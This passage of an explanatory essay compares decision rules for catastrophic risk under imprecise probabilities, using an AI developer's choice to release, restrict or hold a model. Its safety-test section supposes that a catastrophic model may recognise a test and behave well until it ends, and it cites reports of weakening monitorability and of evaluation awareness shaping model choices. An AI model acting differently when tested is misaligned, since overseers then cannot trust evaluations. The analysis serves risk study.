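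The penalty for misspecification applies to the probabilities of the states themselves. Suppose the baseline probabilities are c = 0.005 for catastrophe and 0.1 for ordinary failure. With ξ = 10, release scores −947 and restrict −47, so the developer holds. The minimising distribution for release makes catastrophe almost certain, far above the 0.05 that the evidence was assumed to allow. With ξ = 1000, release scores −0.7 and restrict 2.65, so the developer restricts, and the implied probability of catastrophe under release is 0.014.

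A penalty of this kind also distorts the chance of ordinary failure, even though the developer knows that chance. The act worth −10 after an ordinary failure and 10 otherwise scores 8 under maxmin and smooth ambiguity, but 5.06 under the misspecification penalty with ξ = 10. A developer who trusts the record on ordinary failures should therefore restrict the distortions to c, because otherwise the penalty has the same effect as risk aversion.

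### Separate parameters for bad outcomes and for ignorance

Aversion to bad outcomes and aversion to ignorance can be hard to tell apart in a person's choices, but a designer can give a machine a separate setting for each. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues did this in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (October 2026).

Their first parameter, τ, sets how much weight the system gives to bad outcomes. The system minimises the average of the worst share τ of losses, known in finance as conditional value-at-risk, rather than the average of all losses. With τ = 0.1, only the worst tenth counts. The second parameter is a plausibility cut-off that sets the size of the credal set, with a lower cut-off giving a larger set. A distribution belongs to the set if it makes the observed data at least, say, 0.15 times as probable as the best-fitting distribution does.

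The system then chooses the action that minimises

the largest value, over all q in the credal set, of the expected excess of the loss above a threshold v

The value of v depends on τ. If τ and the cut-off are both 1, the rule reduces to minimising the expected loss under the best estimate. Setting only τ to 1 gives maxmin, and setting only the cut-off to 1 gives aversion to bad outcomes with no allowance for ignorance.

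Löhr and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated driving task. A short route crosses three hazardous squares, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives end in one. Its expected reward is still 20.4, compared with a certain 14 for a long detour. The simulated drivers planned from records that covered each hazardous square between 1 and 50 times. A driver that maximised expected reward under the best estimate nearly always took the short route. One that was averse to bad outcomes but relied only on the best estimate took it as long as the records contained no crash, because it then estimated the danger as zero. A driver that was averse to bad outcomes and also allowed for error in the estimate always took the detour and never crashed.

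The credal set determined the driver's choice when there were few records. The upper probability of a crash was 0.85 after one safe crossing, 0.21 after eight, and 0.09 after twenty. But aversion to ignorance alone would not have kept the driver on the detour, because with enough data the credal set shrinks to the true probability of 10%, and a maxmin driver would then take the short route for its higher expected reward.

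A cautious policy must also consider the worst case of the option that seems safe. The detour has 25 squares before the goal, and each carries some possible risk of a crash. Löhr and colleagues gave the driver 1,000 observations of every safe square, which still left a worst-case crash probability of 0.046 over the whole detour. With far fewer observations, the detour would have looked dangerous too. In the release example, hold corresponds to the detour, and its score of exactly 0 is an assumption. If a rival's release could bring hold's expected utility down to −3, maxmin would select restrict.

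A second simulation involved choosing whether to send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis carried a loss of 20, while unnecessary treatment carried a loss of 6 to 8. The training data contained only about 6 of the 120 or so patients with an atypical form of sepsis. Compared with a standard system, the credal system reduced the average loss in the worst outcomes from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the mean loss over all patients from 1.63 to 1.97. Applying the same rule to a single best estimate also reduced the worst losses, but it tripled the mean loss because the system admitted nearly everyone. When the training data contained 30 of the atypical patients, the standard system's average loss in the worst outcomes fell to 7.4, and a rival way of building credal sets did slightly better than the new one (6.36 against 6.49).

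Löhr and colleagues conclude that their approach avoids catastrophic decisions "while sacrificing little in expected performance". But the mean cost in the hospital simulation rose by about a fifth, and the detour in the driving task gave up almost a third of the expected reward. Whether that loss is small depends on how bad a crash is. A crash scored only −8 in the task, so under that scoring the short route was better on average.

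### Who fixes the edges of the set?

Credal sets replace one precise number with two precise bounds. Someone who thinks it is arbitrary to say that c is 0.005 might find it equally arbitrary to say that c could be 0.05 but not 0.051. The philosopher Jon Williamson argues that if uncertainty about a probability calls for a set of probabilities, then uncertainty about the set seems to call for a set of sets. He concludes that we should keep using a single probability.

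The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a model should be only as complicated as its purpose requires. For example, a model of the tides has to include the moon, which a model of a cannonball's path can leave out. Similarly, a set of probabilities can represent things that a single probability can't, such as the difference between the two developers, but a set of sets may add nothing useful. This is a fair defence of using a set, but it doesn't help in choosing between an upper edge of 0.02 and one of 0.05.

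That choice can determine the result. In the table, the lower edge stays at 0.001 and the upper edge varies. For smooth ambiguity, the weight on the upper edge changes so that the mean stays at 0.005.

| Rule | Upper edge 0.02 | Upper edge 0.05 | Upper edge 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | Restrict | Hold | Hold |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.5 | Restrict | Restrict | Hold |
| Minimax regret | Restrict | Restrict | Hold |
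| Smooth ambiguity | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| E-admissibility, maximality | Release or restrict | Any | Any |

Maxmin is the most sensitive of these rules to the upper edge near 0.05. For the three acts here, it treats the upper edge as the probability of catastrophe, so the developer holds whenever the edge is above 0.0308. Under minimax regret, the developer restricts for any upper edge between about 0.0096 and 0.098. The choice is most stable under smooth ambiguity, but only because that rule has been given a mean probability.

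Where there are data, a statistical cut-off can fix the edges of the set, but the cut-off must itself be chosen. Suppose 37 comparable systems had been released without a catastrophe. By the formula from the driving task, a cut-off of 0.15 puts the upper probability at 0.05, so a maxmin developer holds. A cut-off of 0.5 puts it at 0.019, and the same developer restricts. Löhr and colleagues used 0.15 for driving and 0.95 for the hospital. In their tests on medical images, very low cut-offs made the system give every diagnosis the same probability, which limited the worst losses but raised the average loss considerably.

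A developer can at least report the value at which the decision changes. People who disagree about whether the upper edge is 0.04 or 0.06 may still agree that it is above 0.0308, which is enough to determine the choice under maxmin.

### Why should one extreme distribution decide?

Critics of maxmin object that it gives the most pessimistic member of the committee a veto. If the developer consults one more expert, who puts c at 0.25, and adds that value to the set, the score of release falls from −42.5 to −244.5, however many other experts disagree. Maxmin also gives little weight to the benefits of releasing. Release would beat hold under maxmin only if the utility of release under no failure rose from 10 to more than 60. At 50, maxmin would still reject release, even though its expected utility at the best guess would be 38.75.

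Defenders answer that the set should contain only distributions that the evidence leaves open, so a distribution too far-fetched to influence the decision should not have been included. But each distribution must be either in the set or out of it, even though plausibility comes in degrees. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982 that decision-makers should rate the reliability of each distribution and apply maxmin only to those that are reliable enough. This lets the analyst discount the expert at 0.25, but the analyst must still decide how reliable is reliable enough.

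Smooth ambiguity and entropy penalties avoid the sharp cutoff, but extreme distributions can still dominate. With ξ = 10, one distribution's weight rose from 0.0816 to 0.93 in the evaluation of release. This happened because of the utility of −1000, and any rule that is strongly averse to variation will respond to a loss of that size. For restrict, where the loss from a catastrophe is 100, the same aversion barely changed the score.

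Troffaes considers maxmin suitable for someone interested only in the most pessimistic solution, but this doesn't explain why anyone should be. Probably the best argument for maxmin is that it helps an institution, such as a regulator, that has to satisfy people with very different estimates. The regulator can promise each of them that the expected outcome, by their own estimate, will be no worse than the lower expectation. This promise is more valuable when losses are irreversible, but everyone who would have benefited from the system loses out.

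### Does a rule that permits everything guide anyone?

Under E-admissibility and maximality, no single probability function in the set can rule out an option, but in the release example neither rule rejects anything. Williamson argues that this kind of paralysis reveals a defect in imprecise belief. The encyclopedia replies that the theory was meant to represent an inability to compare some acts, so calling it a defect begs the question.

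Being unable to compare two acts is different from being indifferent between them. If the developer were indifferent between release and restrict, a small improvement to release would make the developer prefer it. Under maximality, release would have to improve by more than 40.5 in every state before the developer had to prefer it to restrict. Until then either choice is permissible, and the decision will depend on factors outside the rule, such as commercial pressure or who takes part in the decision.

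Levi's own answer was to add a second step, in which the decision-maker uses maxmin to choose among the E-admissible acts. In the release example, this means holding. Bradley shows that under this combined rule, as under minimax regret, adding an option can change the choice even if the new option isn't chosen. Suppose one bet pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails, another pays 3 either way, and you know nothing about the coin's bias. Both are E-admissible, and maxmin selects the sure 3. Now add a bet that loses 1 on heads and pays 8 on tails. The sure 3 is no longer best at any bias, so it is no longer E-admissible, and maxmin selects the bet on heads from the remaining two.

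Bradley finds a flaw in every stricter rule and concludes that maximality is a necessary but not sufficient condition for rational choice, so it rules out some acts without endorsing the rest. Even this weak condition can rule out many options when some are worse than others at every probability in the range. If the developer could release the system with a safeguard that costs almost nothing and reduces the damage from a catastrophe, maximality would rule out releasing it without the safeguard. It rules out far fewer options when the range is very wide, as philosophers have found when applying it to the far future.

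Evidence can also narrow the set of acts that the permissive rules allow. If research brought the upper edge of c below 0.0308, hold would no longer be permissible. If it instead raised the lower edge from 0.001 to 0.006, restrict would beat release under every remaining distribution, so release would be ruled out. Maxmin would still recommend hold after that second change, because the lower edge doesn't affect how it ranks these acts.

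## Models that treat catastrophic and ordinary outcomes differently

The rules for credal sets depend on how uncertain an event's probability is, and they give catastrophes no special status. Other models put extra weight on the worst and best outcomes, on unfamiliar outcomes, or on outcomes that occur only in extremely rare states.

### Extra weight on the worst and best outcomes

Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant (2003), in *Choice under Uncertainty with the Best and Worst in Mind*, introduced the neo-additive capacity, where "neo" stands for "non-extreme outcome". An act's Choquet integral with such a capacity is

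value = (1 − δ) × expected utility + δ × [α × worst utility + (1 − α) × best utility]

The expected utility comes from a single baseline distribution. A share δ of the weight moves from this expected utility to the best and worst outcomes, and a fraction α of that share goes to the worst. The model is ordinary expected utility when δ is 0 and Hurwicz's rule for choice under complete ignorance when δ is 1.

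The table applies the formula to the release example, with c set to its best guess of 0.005 and all of δ placed on the worst outcome. The last column is for the act that is worth −10 after an ordinary failure and 10 otherwise.

| δ | Release | Restrict | Hold | Ordinary-failure act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95 | 2.68 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.001 | 1.95 | 2.58 | 0 | 7.98 |
| 0.01 | −7.08 | 1.65 | 0 | 7.82 |
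| 0.03 | −27.14 | −0.40 | 0 | 7.46 |

Restrict becomes better than release when the weight δ reaches 0.0003, and hold becomes best when δ exceeds 0.026. So a weight far too small to notice in everyday choices is enough to change the decision about release.

Putting part of δ on the best outcome changes little. *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* argues that unequal weights on the worst and best outcomes are irrational under Hurwicz's rule. Equal weights only double the two thresholds, to about 0.0006 and 0.053, because the best utility from release is 10 and the worst is −1000.

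Chateauneuf and colleagues use extra weight on the worst and best outcomes to explain why the same person buys both insurance and lottery tickets. The weight on the worst outcome makes insurance worth more than the expected loss. The weight on the best outcome, or optimism, matters more when the prize is large. It can make a ticket worth buying at unfair odds, however small the chance of winning, if the prize is large enough relative to the ticket's price.

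The formula can also be read as alpha-maxmin over the credal set of all distributions that give each state at least 1 − δ times its baseline probability. Here δ measures the ambiguity and α the attitude to it. With δ = 0.026, the probability of catastrophe runs from 0.0049 to 0.0309. The last column of the table falls because the probability of ordinary failure also varies, from 0.097 to 0.123, although the developer knows that it is 0.1.

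Because it distorts a single distribution, a neo-additive capacity also can't reproduce the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn.

### When the worst outcome is extinction

The extra weight on the worst outcome doesn't depend on its probability. Chateauneuf and colleagues point out that even an event with a baseline probability of zero can receive this weight, as long as the chooser doesn't rule it out. A developer with δ = 0.01 restricts at the best guess of 0.005, and would still restrict if the best guess were one in a billion.

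This makes the model a poor guide to reducing risk. Suppose δ is 0.026 and a safety measure halves c from 0.005 to 0.0025. The score for release rises only from −23.1 to −20.7, because 26 points of the penalty remain until the developer can rule out catastrophe altogether.

If extinction is much worse than −1000, the tolerable δ is even smaller. If the utility of catastrophe under release is −B and its baseline probability is zero, release beats hold only if δ is below 8/(8 + B), which is 0.8% when B is 1,000 and 0.008% when B is 100,000. If utility has no lower bound, then for any positive δ, a large enough loss rules out release.

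Ericson and Kruse (2013), in *Preference Representations for Catastrophic Risk Analysis*, describe a related dilemma for expected utility. If utility has no lower bound, outcomes with vanishingly small probabilities can dominate every choice, which they call the "tyranny of catastrophic risks". If it has one, any catastrophe eventually stops affecting the choice as its probability falls. A bound helps a neo-additive chooser less. It limits the penalty to δ × B, but the penalty doesn't shrink as the catastrophe becomes less likely, and someone still has to choose B.

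The penalty can also stop affecting how the acts are ranked. Suppose an analyst admits that an extinction worth −1000 is possible, with negligible probability, even if the developer restricts or holds, because a rival might cause it. All three acts then have the same worst utility and incur the same penalty of 1000δ, so the developer releases at any δ below 1. At δ = 0.03, the developer would instead hold if the analyst left extinction out of the row for hold. This is a serious weakness because hardly any policy makes extinction impossible.

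### Familiar and unfamiliar outcomes

Putting extra weight on unfamiliar outcomes avoids the unwanted effect on ordinary failures. In *Precautionary principle as a rule of choice with optimism on windfall gains*, Basili, Chateauneuf and Fontini (2008) assume that a decision-maker is neutral towards ambiguity when outcomes are familiar, pessimistic about unfamiliar losses and optimistic about unfamiliar gains.

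A simple formula can express these attitudes. Choose a range of familiar utilities and split each outcome's utility into the part within the range, any loss below it and any gain above it. Then

value = expectation of the familiar part + lower expectation of the unfamiliar losses + upper expectation of the unfamiliar gains

If the familiar range in the release example is −10 to 10, the familiar part of release is worth 10 with no failure and −10 with either kind of failure. Its expected value at the best-guess probabilities is 7.90. Catastrophe adds a further loss of 990. Weighting that loss by the pessimistic probability of 0.05 subtracts 49.5, which leaves release with a value of −41.6. Restrict has a value of −1.37, so the developer holds. The act that depends only on ordinary failure still has a value of 8.

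Basili and colleagues say that their representation "mimics" the Restricted Bayes–Hurwicz Criterion, which Ellsberg had proposed in a 1962 doctoral thesis. That criterion is

ρ × expected utility at the best guess + (1 − ρ) × [α × lowest expected utility + (1 − α) × highest expected utility]

Here ρ is the chooser's confidence in the best guess, and the lowest and highest values come from a restricted set of reasonable distributions. The formula for familiar and unfamiliar outcomes uses the same three quantities, but it applies the best guess to familiar outcomes, the lowest expectation to unfamiliar losses and the highest to unfamiliar gains.

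Optimism about unfamiliar gains can cancel caution about unfamiliar losses. Suppose release might also bring a windfall worth 1000, such as cures for many diseases, with a probability that also lies between 0.001 and 0.05. Optimism adds 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 to the score for release, so release scores 7.90 and becomes the best act. A maxmin developer would still hold, because release would score −41.5 under that rule. Advanced AI might bring both kinds of outcome, so a decision-maker with these attitudes will not always be cautious about it.

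The same economists had earlier modelled the opposite attitudes. In *Choices Under Risk and Uncertainty with Windfall Gains and Catastrophic Losses* (Fontini, 2004), the decision-maker is pessimistic about unfamiliar gains and optimistic about unfamiliar losses, and so underestimates both. *Choices Under Ambiguity With Familiar And Unfamiliar Outcomes* (Basili, Chateauneuf and Fontini, 2005) takes the same approach. Modelling these attitudes means exchanging the lower and upper expectations in the formula.

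| Attitude to unfamiliar outcomes | Release | Restrict | Hold | Release with windfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overweights them (2008) | −41.60 | −1.37 | 0 | 7.90 |
| Underweights them (2004, 2005) | 6.91 | 3.04 | 0 | 7.90 |

Without the windfall, one set of attitudes leads the developer to hold and the other to release, so choosing between them requires evidence. Purchases of insurance and lottery tickets support the 2008 version, as does the finding that the students overweighted rare draws from a bag of numbered tickets. But Ericson and Kruse say that people regularly ignore very small probabilities and also regularly overestimate them greatly. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found that people tend to overweight rare events when they read a description of the odds, and to underweight them when they learn the odds by sampling.

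Both kinds of experiment may be relevant to AI developers. Nobody has sampled an AI catastrophe, which makes their situation resemble the experiments with described odds. But a company that has released a dozen systems without disaster is also in much the same position as someone whose samples have missed the rare event, so it may behave as the earlier model predicts. None of this evidence shows which attitude a developer ought to have.

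### Chichilnisky's axioms

Chichilnisky (2000), in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, calls a ranking of acts insensitive to rare events if, for every pair of acts, there is some probability ε such that changing their outcomes on events less likely than ε never reverses their order.

Expected utility is insensitive in this sense when utility is bounded. Suppose utilities lie between −K and K, and one act's expected utility exceeds another's by D. Changing an act's outcomes on an event with probability below ε changes its expected utility by less than 2Kε. If ε = D/(6K), each act's expected utility changes by less than D/3, so the first act still ranks higher. Under the best-guess probability, the expected utility of release exceeds that of restrict by 0.27, so K = 1000 gives ε = 0.000045.

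Chichilnisky's proof does not establish her conclusion that expected utility underestimates catastrophic risks in general. Expected utility disregards an event only if it is too unlikely, given the bound on how bad it can be, to change which act is best. In the release example, the catastrophe has a probability of 0.005, more than a hundred times ε, and it largely determines which act is best.

Chichilnisky proposes three axioms, which require a ranking to be sensitive to rare events, sensitive to frequent events, and continuous and linear in utilities. In *Catastrophic risks*, Chichilnisky (2009) identifies the first axiom as the negation of monotone continuity, an axiom that Kenneth Arrow used to derive expected utility. Chichilnisky (2011) recounts Arrow's own illustration in *Catastrophic Risks with Finite or Infinite States*. If someone prefers 10 cents to 1 cent, and 1 cent to death,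 monotone continuity implies that they should also prefer 10 cents with a small enough chance of death to a safe 1 cent. Arrow granted that this looks outrageous at first sight.

The three axioms lead to the criterion

value = (1 − δ) × expected utility + δ × Φ

where δ lies strictly between 0 and 1, and Φ averages the act's utilities with a purely finitely additive measure. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive: even for an infinite list of exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. A finitely additive measure has to satisfy this only for finite lists. It can therefore give every single state a weight of zero and still give a weight of 1 to all the states together, if there are infinitely many.

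In one of Chichilnisky's examples, the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Φ is the limit that the utilities approach. Suppose state n has probability 1/2ⁿ. One act is worth 10 in the first hundred states and −1000 in all later ones. Its expected utility is almost exactly 10, but Φ is −1000, so with δ = 0.01 it scores −0.1. A second act is worth −1000 only in states 101 to 1,000,000 and 10 everywhere else. Its catastrophe is just as severe and has almost the same probability, but Φ is 10, so its score is almost exactly 10.

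So Φ depends on the far end of the list, which need not be where the worst outcome is. It also treats gains and losses symmetrically because the criterion is linear, so an act that brought a huge benefit in all the late states would receive a bonus. When the utilities do not converge, extending Φ to them relies on the axiom of choice, and Chichilnisky accepts that in some cases no algorithm could produce the decision.

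### What happens with finitely many states

The release example has only three states. A purely finitely additive measure gives each state zero weight, so their total weight is also zero and cannot be 1. Φ therefore vanishes, and only expected utility remains. Dividing catastrophe into infinitely many variants would bring Φ back, but someone would have to decide which variants are at the far end.

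For finitely many states, Chichilnisky instead adds an act's lowest utility to its expected utility. If the weights on these two terms are adjustable, the sum is a Choquet integral for a neo-additive capacity that puts all of δ on the worst outcome, so the thresholds of 0.0003 and 0.026 apply again. Like other Choquet integrals, it loses linearity for acts that rank the states in opposite ways.

Chichilnisky states that this finite version is still sensitive to rare events, but by the paper's own definition it generally isn't. The proof that expected utility is insensitive when there are finitely many states relies on no event being less likely than the least likely state. No ranking can respond to changes in events that don't exist, so the finite version is also insensitive unless some state has zero probability and still counts as possible.

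In *Asteroids*, Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010) apply the approach to asteroid defence, replacing Φ with a single figure for the cost of extinction. An asteroid large enough to cause extinction strikes about once in 100 million years. At a 3% discount rate, they put the expected loss at about 500 million dollars, compared with roughly 66 trillion for severe global warming. They then value extinction at 600 trillion dollars and give it a weight of 1 in 100,000, which adds 6 billion.

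From this they conclude that the world should spend about a tenth as much on asteroid defence as on global warming, which would raise the asteroid budget from 3.9 million dollars a year to 170 million. But 6 billion is about one 11,000th of 66 trillion, and that ratio would cut the budget to about 155,000 dollars. A ratio of one tenth would require a weight of about 0.011, a thousand times the one they chose. They acknowledge that the weight is somewhat subjective, and in this case it determines whether the budget should rise or fall.

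### Hammond's countably additive alternative

In *Catastrophic Risk, Rare Events, and Black Swans*, Hammond (2015) conjectures that a theory could deal with catastrophes, rare events and unforeseen events without giving up countable additivity. Hammond proposes a separate tool for each and leaves combining them to future research.

The analysis of catastrophes uses a critical probability above which no compensation is possible. Suppose a person's utility is 0, no amount of money could raise it above 10, and a catastrophe would reduce it to −1000. If the probability of catastrophe rises from zero to more than 10/1010, or about 0.0099, no payment can make up for the added risk. This is consistent with ordinary expected utility, and it makes "catastrophic" depend on both the loss and its probability.

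For rare events, Hammond uses infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. If catastrophe had an infinitesimal probability ε, release would be worth 8 − 1010ε and restrict 3.2 − 104ε. The comparison starts with the ordinary numbers, 8 and 3.2, and turns to the multiples of ε only if those are equal. A rare catastrophe can therefore decide between options that are otherwise equal, but it can never outweigh an ordinary benefit, so it has much less influence than Chichilnisky intends. Hammond proved a representation theorem for finitely many states, so this approach works at least where Φ vanishes.

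For unforeseen events, Hammond suggests "enlivened" decision trees, which can gain branches as the decision-maker discovers possibilities the original tree left out. The decision-maker can't list those branches in advance, but can treat the value of each option as uncertain because the model may change. A developer could then prefer to restrict an AI system rather than release it, because a restriction would be easier to reverse after a surprise. Hammond says that the approach still lacks an axiomatic justification.

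### One deadly pill in a billion

Chichilnisky's main experimental evidence comes from a hypothetical offer. In 1998, Olivier Chanel asked people to imagine being offered $220,000 to swallow one of a billion identical pills, one of which was deadly. About half refused. A second experiment followed in 2009. In *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018) try to work out what the refusals imply.

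If people maximised their average wealth, counting their life as part of it, refusing would mean that they valued their life at more than 220 trillion dollars. Blasco and Chichilnisky give 1.7 to 7 million dollars as the usual range in the literature. But they also find that risk aversion can explain such a refusal. With an exponential utility function, someone who values their life in that range can be indifferent to the offer. Under a similar function, a coin toss between 100 and 200 dollars has a reasonable value of 149.98 dollars.

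They reject another function, based on a negative power of wealth, because it values the same toss at only 110.30. However, that calculation leaves out the person's other wealth, which the pill calculation includes. If we include 3 million dollars of other wealth, the toss is worth within a cent of 150, so we can't reject this function on those grounds.

Their argument therefore depends on the people who said they would refuse however small the chance of death. Under expected utility, the offer must become acceptable once the chance of death is small enough, because the money is worth something. Under Chichilnisky's criterion, someone who values their life at 3 million dollars will always refuse if δ is above 220,000/3,000,000, or about 0.073.

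This is a very large weight, and the explanation works only if refusing the pill is perfectly safe. But a person with a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying this year runs a one-in-a-billion risk of death about every 30 seconds. If death is possible whether or not they take the pill, the extra weight on the worst outcome applies to both options and cancels out, as it did when extinction was possible under every act.

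The refusals have simpler explanations. People may not believe the stated odds, especially when a stranger offers a fortune for swallowing a pill. They may be unable to tell one in a billion from one in a million, or may object to risking their lives for any amount of money. The money was also imaginary, so they lost nothing by refusing it. Blasco and Chichilnisky don't say how many people took part or how many would refuse whatever the probability, so it is hard to know how common such refusals were.

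### Six models on the same gamble

Ericson and Kruse compare six models of choice under catastrophic risk, using small examples. In the first example, the outcome is 12 in normal times and 0.5 in a catastrophe, which has a probability of 0.005. The average outcome is 11.94. The table gives the certain amount that a risk-averse person would find as good as the gamble under four of the models.

| Model | Treatment of catastrophe | Certain amount |
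|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Probability 0.005 | 10.8 |
| Smooth ambiguity | 40% chance that the probability is 0.05 | 7.1 |
| Rank-dependent utility | Decision weight 0.079 | 4.2 |
| Finite version of Chichilnisky's criterion | Half of all weight on the worst outcome | 0.96 |

(Ericson and Kruse give 4.5 for rank-dependent utility because their decision weights sum to slightly more than 1.) The differences come largely from the chosen parameters. For instance, lowering the weight on the worst outcome from 0.5 to 0.075 makes the last model match rank-dependent utility.

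Their second example is a choice between business as usual, a compromise, and heavy spending to limit the damage from a bad state with a best-guess probability of 0.2. Business as usual has the highest expected utility. Under the finite version of Chichilnisky's criterion, the compromise becomes best when the extra weight on the bad state passes about 0.025, and heavy spending becomes best at about 0.14.

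Ericson and Kruse recommend variational preferences, which generalise Hansen and Sargent's penalty models by allowing many forms of penalty. Suitable penalties reproduce maxmin, expected utility and the finite version of Chichilnisky's criterion. This flexibility is convenient for modelling, but it makes a good fit weak evidence of why people are cautious. Variational preferences also always imply a preference for hedging, so they leave out the optimism about windfalls that Basili and colleagues assume.

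### Utility, unfamiliarity and rarity

These models differ in what makes an outcome catastrophic. A neo-additive chooser gives extra weight to the worst outcome an act can have, even if that outcome is only a minor fault. The model of familiar and unfamiliar outcomes gives extra weight to losses outside past experience. Chichilnisky's argument is about rarity, and her 2009 paper lists the 2008–2009 financial crisis as a catastrophic risk.

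Extinction through loss of control over AI would be extremely bad and unfamiliar, but many people who study it do not consider it rare. The median probability given by AI researchers in the 2023 survey was 10%. Expected utility already responds strongly to a loss that large and likely, so Chichilnisky's case for an extra term does not apply. It applies better to someone who considers extinction possible but puts its probability at one in a billion.

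A market crash caused by automated trading could be rare and very costly, yet familiar enough to analyse using records of earlier crashes. An AI system might also behave in a completely new way but do little harm. The second case would get extra weight only because it is unfamiliar, and the loss would be so small that the extra weight would hardly matter.

Ericson and Kruse suggest a further criterion, that a true catastrophe changes how the world works, including what people can do and what they want. Permanent disempowerment by AI fits this criterion, since people might survive it and even come to accept it. A utility of −1000 assigned to it today would reflect present preferences, and people living afterwards might assign a different number.

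A developer who wants to give AI catastrophe extra weight has to say which feature of the catastrophe justifies it. If the reason is unfamiliarity, the extra weight should fall as similar systems build up a track record. If the reason is the size of the loss, a good track record can lower the estimated probability but gives no reason to reduce the extra weight.

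## Learning from new evidence and deciding in stages

The rule a developer uses to update its beliefs determines how much a track record or a safety test should change them. Bayes's theorem is the standard rule for a single probability distribution, but there are several rules for a set of distributions, and they can permit different acts on the same evidence. Some of these rules also lead people to abandon a plan that looked best at the start, even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

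### Three update rules and one safety test

Suppose the developer in the release example can run a safety test before deciding. A model is catastrophic if its use would cause a catastrophe. Any other model, whether harmless or prone to ordinary failures, passes with probability 0.9. A catastrophic model passes with an unknown probability t, which could be anything from 0 to 1, because the model may recognise the test and behave well until the test is over.

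The most common rule updates every distribution in the credal set by Bayes's theorem and keeps them all. After a pass, the probability of catastrophe is

c × t / (c × t + 0.9 × (1 − c))

This probability is 0 when t = 0 and peaks at 0.05/0.905 = 0.055 when c = 0.05 and t = 1. For a fail, 1 − t replaces t and 0.1 replaces 0.9, so the probability ranges from 0 to 0.05/0.145 = 0.345.

Maximum likelihood updating, for which Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms in 1993, keeps only the distributions that made the observed result most probable, then applies Bayes's theorem to them. A pass is most probable when c = 0.05 and t = 1, and a fail when c = 0.05 and t = 0. Only one distribution remains in each case, so the probability of catastrophe becomes exactly 0.055 after a pass and exactly 0.345 after a fail.

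Dempster's conditioning works on masses. Here the masses are 0.855 on "not catastrophic, passes", 0.095 on "not catastrophic, fails", and 0.001 on "catastrophic", with the test result left open. The other 0.049 could belong to either kind of model. Since a model that isn't catastrophic passes nine times in ten, 0.0441 of it goes on "catastrophic, or else passes" and 0.0049 on "catastrophic, or else fails". After a pass, the rule deletes every possibility in which the model fails. This removes the 0.095, and the rule divides the remaining masses by 0.905. The 0.0049 now applies only to a catastrophic model, so it joins the 0.001. Belief in catastrophe is therefore 0.0059/0.905 = 0.0065. Its plausibility also includes the 0.0441, which could still belong to either kind of model, and is 0.05/0.905 = 0.055.

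| Update rule | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each distribution by Bayes's theorem | 0 to 0.055 | 0 to 0.345 |
| Dempster's conditioning | 0.0065 to 0.055 | 0.311 to 0.345 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.055 | 0.345 |

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that the last two rules agree when the credal set is the core of a convex capacity. The rules differ here because the masses allow small departures from the 90% pass rate, but the original set does not.

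Maxmin ranks acts only by their worst case, so the developer holds under all three updating rules. Under E-admissibility, which permits any act that is best for some distribution in the set, the choice of updating rule matters. After a pass, updating each distribution leaves all three acts permissible, Dempster's conditioning rules out release, and maximum likelihood permits only hold. The maximum likelihood result is hard to defend, because someone who uses that rule here knows before the test that the probability of catastrophe will be above 0.05 whatever the result.

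### When either result widens the range

Oddly, updating each distribution also leaves the developer less certain about c after either a pass or a fail. The range was 0.001 to 0.05, but it widens to 0 to 0.055 after a pass and 0 to 0.345 after a fail. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called dilation, in 1993.

This happens because nobody knows whether a pass is evidence for or against catastrophe. It is evidence against catastrophe if t is below 0.9 and evidence for it if t is above 0.9. Under any single distribution in the set, the probability of catastrophe cannot rise after both a pass and a fail. With c = 0.05 and t = 1, for example, it rises to 0.055 after a pass and falls to 0 after a fail, which averages out to 0.05. The top of the range, however, comes from t = 1 after a pass and from t = 0 after a fail.

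In 2010, the philosopher Roger White used dilation to argue against imprecise belief. He argued that if you know your range will be wider whatever you learn, you should already have the wider range. James Joyce replied that the range is only a summary of the belief. Two people with the same range can disagree about which distributions lie at its top, and what a pass means depends on those details.

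In real safety tests, t is unknown. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. These changes make it harder to tell whether a model passed only because it recognised the test.

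Knowing how often a model notices a test would not be enough to estimate t, because a model can notice without behaving differently. Audits by the AI developer Anthropic provide more relevant evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for the model Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect, which t depends on.

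Even partial knowledge of t would help. If the developer could show that a catastrophic model passes at least as often as any other, the range after a fail would be 0 to 0.05 instead of 0 to 0.345. If they could show that t is below 0.54, a maxmin developer would restrict after a pass instead of holding.

Without such knowledge, the test can do harm. Suppose earlier research has already lowered the upper edge of c from 0.05 to 0.03. A maxmin developer then restricts, with a score of 0.08. The upper edge rises to 0.033 after a pass and to 0.236 after a fail, and restrict then scores −0.25 or −21.2 respectively. The developer therefore switches from restrict to hold whatever the result. By the developer's own standards before the test, preventing the test would be worth up to 0.08.

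An expected utility maximiser never has a reason to refuse a free test result, because they can always ignore it. If c = 0.005 and t = 0.5, for example, they would release after a pass and restrict after a fail. This plan has a value of 4.72, compared with 2.95 for releasing without a test, so the test is worth 1.77 to them.

### Sets too wide to learn from

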